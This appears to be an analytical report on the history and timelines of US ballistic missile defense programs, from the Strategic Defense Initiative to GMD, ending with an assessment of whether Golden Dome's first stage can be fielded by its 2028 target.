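President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983. In July 1987, the Pentagon's acquisition board approved a first phase with hundreds of satellites carrying interceptors and another 1,000 interceptors on the ground. According to CSIS, it was meant to stop 40 percent of the first wave of Soviet missiles and half of the heaviest ones, the SS-18s. Each satellite would have carried ten interceptors, making it an attractive target for anti-satellite weapons, so the designers switched to Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that would orbit separately, each with its own sensor and computer. Reviews in 1989 found the concept feasible, and it was cleared for demonstration in 1990.

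In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the first President Bush cut the Strategic Defense Initiative's goal to stopping limited attacks of up to 200 warheads, with 1,000 interceptors in space and 750 on the ground. Congress ordered a ground-based system that year and explicitly excluded Brilliant Pebbles, the planned space-based interceptor. President Clinton's first defense secretary, Les Aspin, ended the space-based part in 1993. The initiative had lasted ten years without fielding a system, but technology from its experiments went into THAAD, the Aegis interceptor and GMD's kill vehicle.

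Navy Area, which began in the early 1990s, was meant to let Aegis ships protect ports and coastal forces from short-range missiles near the end of their flight. The Pentagon canceled it in December 2001 after its costs passed the legal limit at which the Pentagon must certify a program to Congress as essential or end it.

The Airborne Laser, a chemical laser in a converted Boeing 747, was meant to destroy missiles while their motors were still burning. The Air Force awarded the main contract in 1996. The Kinetic Energy Interceptor, begun in 2003, would have used a very fast booster to catch missiles early in their flight. The Multiple Kill Vehicle, begun in 2004, would have put several small kill vehicles on each GMD interceptor so one interceptor could attack a warhead and the decoys around it.

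The Obama administration ended or cut back all three in the same budget, in April 2009, terminating the two interceptor programs and reducing the laser to a technology demonstration. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *EPAA Phase 4* quotes the official explanation that the Pentagon was moving money away from immature technology, systems that needed "unrealistic concepts of operations", and defenses against threats that did not exist. The explanation doesn't separate the programs, but the complaint about operations probably referred mainly to the laser, because the aircraft would have had to circle close to enemy launch sites. The laser shot down two missiles in tests in 2010, one with solid fuel and one with liquid, but it was still cancelled, and the aircraft made its last flight in 2012. The idea behind the Multiple Kill Vehicle returned in the Next Generation Interceptor.

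### How many starts reached the field

The United States started ten ballistic missile defense programs, if the Strategic Defense Initiative and Brilliant Pebbles count as one and Sentinel counts as part of Safeguard. Four of the ten, or 40 percent, produced a fielded system.

The share depends on what qualifies as a start:

| Way of counting | Fielded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The ten starts above | 4 of 10 | 40% |
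| Adding three more cancelled interceptor programs | 4 of 13 | 31% |
| Also adding the Army's Patriot PAC-3 | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| Ten starts, but with Nike-Zeus merged into Safeguard and the Multiple Kill Vehicle treated as a part of GMD | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The three extra cancellations are the Redesigned Kill Vehicle (2015 to 2019) and two programs that CSIS describes. The Army proposed the Low Altitude Defense system in 1979 to protect missile silos with small nuclear interceptors, and the program ended in 1983. The SM-3 Block IIB, a European-based interceptor against ICBMs, was announced in 2009 and ended in March 2013. It might have needed a 27-inch-wide missile, which would not fit the Navy's existing launchers, and a type of solid-fuel motor that nobody had developed. Patriot PAC-3, a short-range system, first deployed in 2003. None of the counts includes the Next Generation Interceptor,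 whose outcome is unknown, or early studies such as the Army Air Forces' Project Wizard of 1946. Including the early studies would lower the share further.

Systems meant to protect the whole country give a similar result from even fewer cases. Of Nike-Zeus, Safeguard, the Strategic Defense Initiative and GMD, only Safeguard and GMD were fielded, and Safeguard was short-lived. The Congressional Research Service's *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense* lists four major long-range programs since the early 1980s that relied on collision to destroy their targets. Two were experiments and a third became GMD, the only one to reach the field.

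None of the ten efforts had fielded anything five years after development began. Two (GMD and Aegis) had done so within ten years, three in total within 12, and four within 16.

### What a forecaster can infer

How long a new program should take depends first on its stage. A proposal only now receiving its first study money has roughly a 30 to 50 percent chance of success and should take 13 to 17 years if it succeeds. A program entering development should take about 10 or 11 years. The Next Generation Interceptor is a partial check on that figure. Its contracts date from 2021 and its first delivery is due nine years later, in 2030, though that date may still slip. A government ordering a system whose interceptor has already hit targets could reasonably hope to field at least a small first installment in two or three years.

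That last estimate rests on GMD and Aegis, which the same president ordered on the same day. Two programs are too few to establish a rule, and the estimate doesn't apply to a weapon that has not yet intercepted a target. Safeguard, the only one of the four fielded programs ordered before its first intercept, took seven years.

A forecast that a program will field something in ten years should also allow for the system being much smaller than its sponsors described. Sentinel was to have 700 interceptors, but Safeguard, which replaced it, opened with a limit of 100. The largest of the Clinton administration's plans for what became GMD had 250 interceptors, and the system now has 44. Both ended up at less than a fifth of their planned size.

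If every new program had a 20 percent chance of fielding something within five years, there would still be about an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) that none of ten would do so. The true chance is probably lower than 20 percent, but ten starts are too few to show that it is close to zero.

The starts are also not independent, so they amount to fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. THAAD, Aegis and GMD all grew out of technical work under the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the same agency ran all three for years. Five of the six failed programs ended, or were cut to a demonstration, during a new president's first year in office, so their failure may reflect changes of government as much as engineering difficulty.

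The start dates are also uncertain. The Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command chronology shows the Army paying for experimental Nike-Zeus hardware in March 1956, eleven months before the main development contract. GAO dates the start of GMD's development to 2002, which would cut the program's timeline from 7.4 years to under three.

The programs also had different purposes. Only GMD was a new national defense that destroyed its targets by colliding with them, so the sample for that task is one program. Whether to give GMD more weight than the others is a matter of judgment and can't be determined from the medians.

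An earlier forecast shows where this kind of reasoning goes wrong. In *National Missile Defense* (1999), Kirby, an Army officer at the Army War College, reviewed earlier attempts to defend the country, judging each by the threat, the technology, the cost and the effect on the balance with Moscow. He concluded that the government would again put off deployment at the decision planned for 2000, and that the old objections would delay or prevent even a limited system.

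Kirby was right about 2000, when Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor. But GMD began limited operations five and a half years after he finished the paper. The ABM Treaty, one of the main obstacles he described, had ended by June 2002, and by then the kill vehicle had hit its target in several tests. Past programs were a fair guide to how long the hardware would take, but Kirby could not use them to predict when a president would decide to deploy it.

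## What set the pace, and how fast has the United States gone in an emergency?

Kirby's failure to foresee Bush's order raises the question of how much of the delay politics caused. There is good evidence for two explanations, partly because they account for different delays. One is that presidents, Congress and the ABM Treaty held back defenses that engineers could have built sooner. The other is that the interceptors did not work well enough, and finding out why took years.

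### Years lost, by cause

The table sorts the main delays by cause. It measures each one against the planned date or by how long the interruption lasted.

| Cause | Clearest cases, in years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved engineering and poor workmanship | THAAD's first unit against the 1992 plan (more than 10); the cancelled Redesigned Kill Vehicle (4); GMD's guidance fault (3.5); the first Aegis intercept (2.3) | About 20 |
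| Production and construction | The Aegis site in Poland (5); the Next Generation Interceptor's motor (1.5) | About 6.5 |
| Political and treaty decisions | The move from Sentinel to Safeguard (up to 2.5); GMD between Clinton's deferral and Bush's order (up to 2.3) | Up to 5 |
| Flight testing | GMD's first test with two interceptors (about 13, all after fielding) | Little before fielding |
| Money | THAAD's restructured test program (more than 0.5) | Mostly impossible to separate |

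These totals are rough. THAAD accounts for half of the engineering total, and some of its delay came from budget shifts and a factory explosion. Without THAAD, engineering still accounts for about ten years, twice the figure for politics. The political figures are upper limits, because engineers kept working through both disputes. Lack of money probably caused more delay than the table shows, since it usually slowed work that was already in trouble.

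The table leaves out the years without a program, when politics mattered far more. From 1976 to 2004 the country had no defense against ICBMs, and for most of that time the ABM Treaty banned sea-based, space-based and mobile defenses. Once Bush had withdrawn from the treaty and ordered deployment, MDA had interceptors in silos in under two years.

But that speed depended on kill vehicles from the 1990s. A president who gave the same order in 1984 would have had one successful collision to build on, and the target in that test was heated. THAAD and Aegis, which the treaty did not stop, still took 19 and 15 years from first study to first fielding.

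Politics largely determined when the United States started and stopped building missile defenses, but engineering accounted for most of the time in between. The period since 2002 is a fairly good test of whether politics set the pace. The ABM Treaty no longer applies, MDA has had exemptions from the normal rules, and the Pentagon had spent over $194 billion on the agency's work by the end of fiscal 2022, according to GAO's *Annual Goals Unmet for Deliveries and Testing* (2023). The replacement for the homeland interceptor is still ten years late.

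### Why GMD tests are so rare

Flight testing did little to delay GMD's fielding, because MDA fielded the system before finishing the tests. Since then, the slow pace of testing has limited how quickly anyone could find the system's faults.

According to GAO's *Next Generation Interceptor Program Should Take Steps to Reduce Risk* (2024), GMD has averaged one intercept test every 1.73 years. It has never had more than two successful intercept tests within two years since testing of the fielded type began in 2006. The average seems to come from dividing the 17.3 years between September 2006 and December 2023 by ten tests. Ten tests have only nine gaps between them, so the average wait was about 1.9 years. A law passed in 2016 requires a GMD flight test every year, with exceptions, but MDA attempted only three intercepts in the next seven years.

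Other programs tested much faster. Nike-Zeus attempted 13 intercepts in 17 months. GMD itself made eight attempts between October 1999 and December 2002, or about one every five months, although these were simpler tests of prototypes on substitute rockets. In 2013 MDA made five successful SM-3 intercepts in less than eight months, according to *Department of Defense Says No to Increased GMD Testing* (2014), on the specialist blog Mostly Missile Defense.

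In 2012 Congress asked the Pentagon whether it could fly three GMD tests every two years. Mostly Missile Defense, citing a trade publication, says the Pentagon called this infeasible because of the tests' complexity, but GAO says the Pentagon's 2013 assessment found that it should be possible with more money. Both could be right if the Pentagon meant that it could not do this within its existing budget. GAO doubted that MDA could do it in any case, because the agency had never tested that fast, its tests kept falling behind schedule, and later ones would be harder.

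Part of the delay comes from studying the test results. Mostly Missile Defense's *FY 2013 Defense Authorization Act Urges (likely unsuccessfully) Accelerated GMD System Testing* (2012) quotes two officials on the pace of GMD testing. Michael Gilmore, then head of DOT&E, told a House committee that each test produced over a terabyte of data and that one flight a year was the best average in a decade. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, MDA's director, told senators that testing faster would prevent thorough analysis and make further failures more likely. The Welch panel had made a similar complaint about THAAD.

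A failed test takes much longer to deal with. After the guidance fault of December 2010, MDA needed three and a half years to hit a target with the same type of kill vehicle. MDA explained that it had redesigned critical parts and set manufacturing requirements new to the aerospace industry (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2014). Separately, O'Reilly (2012) expected that improving the reliability of the interceptors' components and testing the improvements would take three years.

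The longest gap, however, lasted four years and nine months and followed a successful test in March 2019, so failures do not explain it. Interceptors were scarce by then. GAO found that one MDA had expected in fiscal 2018 arrived about three years late after a contractor mishandled an electronic part. By 2023 only one interceptor was still in production, and MDA had set it aside for the next test.

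Targets cause delays too, because MDA has to build or buy a missile that behaves like an enemy's and then launch it successfully. MDA planned its first test against an ICBM target for 2015. By early 2014 a spokesman was saying the test would happen in 2015 or 2016, when a suitable target became available, but it took place in May 2017. Mostly Missile Defense, citing GAO, reported that MDA had earlier cancelled its contract for ICBM targets because it did not expect to need one until 2020.

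The tests also need a large stretch of empty ocean, with ships and radars to record them. GAO reported that conflicts over test ranges delayed two Aegis flights in fiscal 2019. Four weeks before another test, MDA cut the number of targets from two to one because of safety concerns at the range.

Cost also limits the pace of testing. The 2019 GMD test cost $210.2 million, against an estimate of $151.5 million, and neither figure includes the two interceptors. An SM-3 test in the same year cost $45.8 million. Mostly Missile Defense's *How Much Do GMD Tests Cost?* (2012) put the full cost of a GMD intercept test at perhaps $300 million or more, nearly 4 percent of MDA's annual budget at the time. MDA can afford one such test a year, but a second would compete for money with the agency's other work.

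These problems can add up to long delays. MDA first planned to fire two GMD interceptors at one target in fiscal 2006 but did not do so until 2019. GAO, quoted in The National Interest's *Missile Defense in Trouble?*, attributed the delay to failed tests, development problems, the priority given to fielding and, at the end, faulty software.

### Plans for more tests

MDA regularly plans more tests than it carries out. GAO compared its original plan for fiscal 2022 with what happened:

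| Type of test | Planned | Conducted |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 9 | 6 |
| Ground, using simulated attacks | 9 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity, under operational conditions | 7 | 2 |

The agency also carried out four of five flight tests that it added later. MDA dropped an Aegis test after its own analysis showed that the flight would not meet its goals. Work at the new radar in Alaska interfered with a tracking test, and another agency postponed a hypersonic flight that MDA had hoped to learn from. No flight was missed because an interceptor failed. One of the six flights that took place was wasted because the aircraft carrying the target had a cabin pressure problem.

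The Space Force took over the radar in Alaska in February 2026, more than four years after MDA announced its initial fielding.

The 2022 results were typical. From fiscal 2017 to 2022, MDA carried out 31 of 57 planned flight tests. Over the ten years to 2019, it completed only 37 percent of its planned testing on the original schedule. In 2015 officials told GAO that the plan left no room for failed targets, failed tests or repeat tests, so almost any problem disrupted the tests that followed. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which MDA hired to review its scheduling, made six recommendations in February 2022. MDA had addressed three by the following year.

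MDA has only partly solved the shortage of test resources that led DOT&E to reject its test plan in December 2024. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System* says that MDA has full funding to replace one test ship but only partial funding for a second ship and its radar. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth has moved to limit DOT&E, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026).

MDA now wants to test more often. Collins told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that a "High Frequency Test Strategy" would combine flight, ground and cybersecurity testing and provide opportunities to test at least every quarter. Quarterly testing would not be an increase if any flight test counts, since MDA carried out ten in fiscal 2019 and ten in fiscal 2022. It would be a large change if the agency means quarterly tests of the whole system, and a much larger one if it means quarterly GMD intercepts, which Collins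 did not say.

MDA's experience with ground tests suggests what could go wrong. In 2019 it replaced large campaigns with short "sprints". It completed more of them, but independent testers told GAO that the sprints produced less data and took place before the software and data needed to check the models were ready. The strategy is also "schedule-based", meaning that the calendar determines when a test happens. That should keep the pace up if officials are willing to fly with parts missing or to learn less from each flight.

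### The fastest cases

Missile defense engineers have sometimes worked very quickly, usually because of a war or some other urgent threat.

| Case | Start | Ready or used | Time | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nike-Zeus as an anti-satellite weapon | Spring 1962 | Summer 1963 | About 15 months | Missile, radars and test range |
| Improved Patriot missiles for the Gulf War | August 1990 | January 1991 | About 5 months | A finished design and a few missiles |
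| Patriot clock correction | February 11, 1991 | February 26, 1991 | 15 days | Batteries in combat |
| Satellite shootdown | January 2008 | February 2008 | About 6 weeks | SM-3 interceptors and Aegis ships |
| Two tracking satellites (HBTSS) | Early 2021 | February 2024 | About 3 years | Earlier concept studies |
| Software updates during the fighting with Iran | 2025 and 2026 | 2025 and 2026 | Not published | Ships and batteries in combat |

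In 1962 McNamara asked the Army to prepare Nike-Zeus to destroy satellites, an effort later known as Program 505. Engineers gave the missile longer-lasting batteries, better steering and a more powerful booster. In a May 1963 test at Kwajalein, it passed close to an orbiting rocket stage, and that summer the Army began keeping a missile ready there. Nike-Zeus became a usable anti-satellite weapon within months of McNamara's decision not to deploy it against ICBMs because satellites were much easier targets than warheads, with predictable paths and no decoys, and because the weapon would have carried a nuclear charge.

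The Patriot was built to shoot down aircraft, and the Army had already begun adapting it to ballistic missiles before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Army had only a handful of the improved missiles at that point, but because the design was finished, manufacturers working around the clock were able to deliver hundreds in the five months before the war began in January.

During the 1991 Gulf War, a software fault made Patriot's clock drift the longer the system ran. After 100 hours, the radar looked for an incoming Scud more than 600 meters from the right place. Israeli data revealed the problem on February 11, and the Army released a correction five days later. The correction took another ten days to reach the battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. It arrived on February 26, the day after a Scud hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers.

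In early 2008 an American spy satellite that had failed soon after launch was about to fall to Earth with a tank of toxic fuel. MDA and the Navy changed the software on a few interceptors and ships, and on February 20 the cruiser Lake Erie hit the satellite at an altitude of about 250 km. The preparations took roughly six weeks. The Navy planned to undo the changes afterwards, so the fleet did not gain a new weapon.

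The HBTSS satellites are the most impressive case because they were new hardware. Collins said that contractors designed and built both within 36 months and that they took part in their first test 119 days after launch. Thirty-six months is less than half the seven-year average in the Institute for Defense Analyses study. But HBTSS is a two-satellite demonstration, and low-orbiting satellites pass over any one place only briefly. MDA intends the Space Force to provide the capability through a much larger network.

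According to Collins, MDA sent deployed ships 15 rapid software updates during the recent fighting, based on combat in the Red Sea and the defense of Israel. He said the agency also sent several to THAAD batteries at the request of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. He did not say how long each update took. DOT&E says the THAAD updates should still go through operational testing, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much they helped.

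Routine upgrades are slower. The Navy certified a major Aegis software version in the spring of 2025, and a year later it was still "slated for installation".

### Does the pattern hold?

These cases suggest that changing equipment already in the field takes a few days to a few years, while fielding a new interceptor takes most of a decade or more. Even GMD, the fastest of the four programs, took 7.4 years from the start of development to first fielding. THAAD's second attempt, which could draw on what was learned from the first, still took almost eight years from its new contract to its first battery.

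The first half has more exceptions. The 2010 guidance fault was in an existing kill vehicle, but engineers were slow to correct it because they could not at first reproduce it. In December 2023, MDA tested the option of using only two of the GMD rocket's three stages, but it did not deploy that option until fiscal 2026.

Work on Guam has been even slower, though most of the equipment already existed. MDA proposed the island's defenses in March 2022 and now expects an interim capability by 2027 and the first full version by 2029. The environmental review alone took two and a half years, which Collins described as on schedule. Existing equipment can be adapted quickly if the engineers understand the problem and nobody has to build a new site.

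The best counterexample among new interceptors is Israel's Iron Dome. The Israeli government chose the design in 2007 and fielded the first battery in 2011. But Iron Dome was designed to stop short-range rockets, which are slower than ballistic missiles and carry no decoys, and its interceptors explode near the target instead of having to hit it.

Outside missile defense, the Navy began the Polaris submarine missile in 1956 and sent it on patrol in 1960. Nike-Zeus had the highest national priority in the same years but was never fielded, so priority alone does not explain the difference. Polaris only had to hit a fixed target, and the Navy had permission to build it in quantity.

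War does not make factories much faster either. Hindustan Times' *Pentagon Widens Patriot Missile Order to Nearly $59 Billion* reports that each of the latest Patriot missiles takes years to produce. Lockheed Martin has agreed to more than triple its output, to 2,000 a year, but only by 2030. It also proposes a cheaper version, built partly with European suppliers, and hopes to begin testing it in 2028.

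The United States has not yet produced a clear exception of its own, but it has planned one. The Space Force awarded its first contracts for interceptors in orbit in November 2025. It plans a final test in 2029, in which an interceptor would have to destroy a missile in flight, and would start purchases in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. An intercept by the end of 2029 would come at most about four years after the contracts. Of the five programs in the base rate, only GMD reached its first intercept faster, and it had inherited its kill vehicle.

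## Can Golden Dome meet its 2028 date?

The interceptors in orbit are one part of Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole country. The official date is now summer 2028, but only for a first stage that connects and upgrades systems the military already has. A second stage with new kinds of weapons is due in 2035. The first stage could be running on time in some form if Congress pays for it. The full shield Trump ordered in 2025 will not be ready by 2028, and officials no longer plan for it to be.

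### From three years to ten

Trump set the goal in an executive order of January 27, 2025, which appeared in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025). Since 2002, the order complained, American policy had been only to stay ahead of "rogue-nation threats" and accidental launches. Trump wanted a defense against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including "peer" powers, which in practice means China and Russia. He gave the defense secretary 60 days to submit a design and a plan for carrying it out. The plan had to include:

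- interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles during the boost phase
- interceptors for the last part of a missile's flight, to protect cities
- faster deployment of satellites that track missiles
- ways to destroy missiles before launch
- weapons that work without a collision, to support the interceptors

The order set no date for any of this to work, but in May 2025 Trump promised an operational shield before the end of his term for $175 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget* describes that figure as the White House's estimate for the next three years.

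General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs the program, described a different plan on September 17, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this was the first time a Pentagon official had publicly explained how the order would be carried out.

| | Trump's order and announcement, 2025 | Guetlein's plan, 2026 |
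|---|---|---|
| Ready by | January 2029, the end of Trump's term | Summer 2028 for the first stage, 2035 for the second |
| Defends against | Missiles of all kinds, from any country | In the first stage, an attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike |
| Official cost | $175 billion | $185 billion through 2035 |

A decapitation strike is a surprise attack meant to kill or isolate a country's leaders before they can order a response. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, points out that defending against one is a much smaller job than the one in Trump's executive order. The other half of the first stage is the task GMD already has, which the order treated as too modest.

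The official cost rose by about 6 percent, while the period for spending it grew from about three years to ten. This has much the same effect as a rebaseline, though nobody announced a delay. Guetlein can now deliver the first stage on schedule without delivering most of what Trump ordered.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system that fully carries out the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That estimate covers twice as many years as Guetlein's and probably a much larger system, so the two do not directly conflict. Guetlein says outside analysts don't understand the design. But David Mosher, who directs the CBO's national security analysis, says the Pentagon refused to brief the office on it.

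### The state of the work

On September 14, 2026, Guetlein told a conference that the program had set up its first operational site and was building others across the country. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that he also said space-based interceptors, command-and-control systems, radars and some munitions were under contract. He said the program had successfully tested its command-and-control system in December 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, and that he was confident of having "an operational capability in the summer of '28".

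Guetlein keeps most of the design secret so that adversaries cannot prepare for it. Outsiders must rely mostly on his word for what the site can do and how hard the tests were. "Operational site" is also ambiguous, like the terms MDA has used for earlier systems. It could mean that equipment has arrived or that crews can fight with it.

Northern Command has set up Joint Task Force Gold to run the new defenses, according to the Department of War (2026), the name the Pentagon now uses. MDA is responsible for joining the parts into one system and testing it.

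SpaceX won some of the largest contracts. *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the company received $4.16 billion for satellites that track moving targets in the air and $2.29 billion for a military data network. Senate appropriators objected that the Space Force had abandoned "meaningful competition" in both cases, and their draft bill would limit such awards. The two projects are probably the satellite networks that press reports describe as part of Golden Dome. Competition for the Next Generation Interceptor also ended early, and that program's delays came afterward.

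### Money for 2027

Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April 2026, an eighth of the official cost, according to Guetlein's testimony that month, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026). Nearly all of it came from a law passed in July 2025 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Other accounts put the total at $24 billion to $25 billion, probably because they count other missile defense items in the same law. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists $7.2 billion for military sensors in space, $5.6 billion for space-based and boost-phase interceptors, and $250 million for directed energy weapons such as lasers.

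By August 2026 the program had committed 90 percent of that money, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). For fiscal 2027, which began in October, the Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion, $17.1 billion of it through another reconciliation bill. Guetlein warned in an August speech that if Congress did not find a solution, "there is no Golden Dome because there is no funding" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

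Several things have happened since then:

- In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated that the reconciliation money was unlikely to come.
- In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offered $9.4 billion in the regular budget instead. That is about $8.1 billion short of the full request, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* calculated.
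- On November 23, the White House asked Congress to put $5 billion for Golden Dome into the next stopgap spending law. Without it, the White House said, the program could not continue the production it had started, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026).
- In early December the reconciliation bill appeared to have hit a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

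The current stopgap law expires on December 11 and gives Golden Dome no new money. Republicans will also lose the chance to pass a party-line bill when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

The objections to funding Golden Dome through reconciliation come largely from people who support the program. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the Republican-led Senate committee said relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success. Senator Deb Fischer, the Republican chair of the Senate's missile defense subcommittee, wants regular appropriations because they would give more certainty. A funding gap of several months would matter a great deal to a program with about 20 months left before its deadline.

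### Interceptors in orbit

The Space Force is developing its orbiting interceptors through a prize competition with four milestones. In April 2026 it announced awards worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies, including SpaceX, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and Anduril. Large production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office judges the interceptors feasible.

The first milestone tested parts on the ground, such as propulsion and the software that passes sensor data to an interceptor. On August 11 Guetlein announced that all 12 companies had passed. But on November 30 CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* reported that officials had dropped five companies from parts of the competition for performing too poorly at that milestone. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics lost their places in the software group, though SpaceX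 can still compete on hardware. Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace lost theirs in the group working on how to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. Both accounts can be true if every company met the minimum and officials then kept only the best in each group. Firefly was not on the published list of 12, so it had probably joined through one of the others.

For the second milestone, companies must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million.

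Official statements about what comes next seem to conflict. When the Space Force announced the 12 companies, Colonel Bryon McClain said that it would "demonstrate an initial capability in 2028". The headline on the article by Tingley (2026), *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome*, has the interceptors "ready by 2028". By August, however, ExecutiveGov was citing a schedule in which the first test against a missile in flight comes in 2029. The statements fit together fairly well if they describe different events:

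| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Ground tests of parts |
| 2027 | Flight tests begin, with interceptors aimed at a point in space |
| 2028 | Demonstration of an "initial capability" in orbit; separately, the first stage of Golden Dome opens, using existing systems |
| 2029 | Final test, in which an interceptor must find and destroy a missile in flight |
| 2030 | Purchases can begin |

On this reading, the 2028 demonstration would stop short of destroying a missile. In April, the Space Force may instead have meant an intercept, and the date may have slipped a year by August. Either way, no official schedule has working interceptors in orbit by summer 2028.

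In April, Guetlein told a House subcommittee that space-based missile defense might cost too much even for Golden Dome, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome’s 12-figure spending* (2026).

China may already have tried what the United States plans for 2029. According to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile in late October at a missile launched from Earth. It is the first publicly known attempt of its kind, and Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit. The satellite had been in orbit only since March. This suggests that a first US attempt by 2029 is realistic, though nobody outside China knows how many years of work came before the launch.

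### What money did for the Glide Phase Interceptor

Hypersonic glide vehicles separate from a rocket and maneuver through the upper atmosphere, where GMD and the SM-3 cannot reach them. MDA is developing the Glide Phase Interceptor, built by Northrop Grumman, to stop them. The interceptor's delivery date has moved twice in about a year.

In 2025 Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), told a House subcommittee that the first deliveries of the Glide Phase Interceptor (GPI) had slipped from 2032 to 2035. He blamed budget and technical problems and the decision to choose a single contractor earlier than planned. The next year, after the reconciliation money arrived, he said MDA was trying to deliver four years sooner, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Says GPI To Deliver Four Years Faster After Previous Delays*. That would be 2031, a year before the original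 date.

So more money can cut four years from a planned schedule, at least when a shortage of money helped add them, but it may not cut four years from the actual work. Extra money moved THAAD's planned fielding date earlier in 1997, but the program had lost that gain by the following spring. MDA's 2017 plan to speed up the Redesigned Kill Vehicle made that program longer. The prospect of Golden Dome money has not brought forward the Next Generation Interceptor's delivery date either.

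MDA plans a 2027 demonstration, Project Maverick, that would track and engage glide vehicles from the East Coast. Collins told the House that if it works, its equipment could supplement existing defenses. MDA also plans to test a prototype of a cheaper interceptor against a target in 2028. Both are experiments, and neither is likely to add much to the first stage by summer 2028.

### Upgrades and new weapons

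Past missile defenses took a median of 10.6 years from the start of development to first fielding, but that figure isn't a fair comparison for Golden Dome's first stage, which mostly connects and expands existing systems. The table compares each part of Golden Dome with programs that did similar work. It measures time for the first stage from Trump's January 2025 order and for the orbiting interceptors from their first contracts in November 2025.

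| Part | Planned date | Time that similar work took | Date at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Summer 2028 | 2.5 years from order to first fielding, or 5.7 if later expansions count | Mid-2027 to late 2030 |
| Interceptors in orbit, first hit | 2029 | About 7 years from go-ahead | Late 2032 |
| Interceptors in orbit, first fielding | After 2030 | 10.6 years from development start | Mid-2036 |

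The planned date for the first stage, about three and a half years after the order, is within the range of past programs. But the closest parallel, MDA's work to link existing systems on Guam, will have taken about five years to reach an interim capability if it keeps to its present date. The same pace would put Golden Dome's first stage in about 2030. However, Guam needed a long environmental review and sites for new equipment, while Golden Dome can begin with bases and radars that have been working for years.

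Connecting the systems is probably the easiest part. In the Middle East, MDA's existing command network has already allowed Aegis, THAAD and Israeli batteries to fire at missiles that their own radars had not found. MDA is also developing software to link the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force networks, and expects to field it in 2027 and 2028. In October 2026, Sean Gainey, a retired general who led the Army's missile defense command, favored improving defenses through software because hardware changes "require years to build", according to MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*.

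Adding interceptors will be harder. Guetlein plans to improve, multiply and connect existing systems, but the war with Iran used up most of the THAAD stock, and faster Patriot production and the first Next Generation Interceptor are not due until 2030. The Senate committee's draft bill includes $32 billion for more defensive interceptors, but few of those missiles could arrive by summer 2028.

Sensors are another risk. Trump's order called for a new layer in the constellation of low-orbiting satellites that the Space Development Agency is building. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the agency had overestimated how ready some of its technology was, including the basic spacecraft, and that the extra work had added to delays. The agency signs new contracts every two years whether or not the earlier satellites perform well. It has no schedule for the constellation as a whole,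 and the military commands that would use the satellites told GAO they had too little information about when or whether they would get what they needed. If the first stage depends on these satellites, they could easily be its slowest part.

The orbiting interceptors are on a much faster schedule than comparable weapons. The best argument for that schedule is that two tracking satellites went from design to completion in 36 months. Politics may be as large a risk as engineering, because the final test falls in 2029, the first year of a new presidency. Of the six earlier missile defense efforts that were never fielded, five ended or shrank in a new president's first year, including Brilliant Pebbles, the previous American plan for interceptors in orbit.

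The second stage is hard to compare with past programs because it includes lasers, quantum technology and new sensors at different levels of maturity. The nearest precedent for the lasers, the Airborne Laser, took 14 years from its main contract to its first shootdown and never entered service.

### Reasons for confidence

Guetlein gave senators several reasons in April to expect success. He said the technology already exists and the program is "primarily a social engineering and organizational challenge", meaning the hard part is getting many agencies to work together. He described a modular design in which each part can work on its own and be replaced without rebuilding the rest. Prizes attract companies that do not usually work for the Pentagon, and a coalition of contractors, accountable to one another, is building the command system.

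The claim about organization is mostly right for the first stage and doubtful for the second. Past kill vehicles failed because of thrusters, batteries and wiring, and nobody has publicly shown that an interceptor fired from orbit can hit a missile. The modular design is an advantage if it works as he describes, because a late satellite would weaken the system without preventing it from starting operation. The design would also make it easier to start operating with very little in place.

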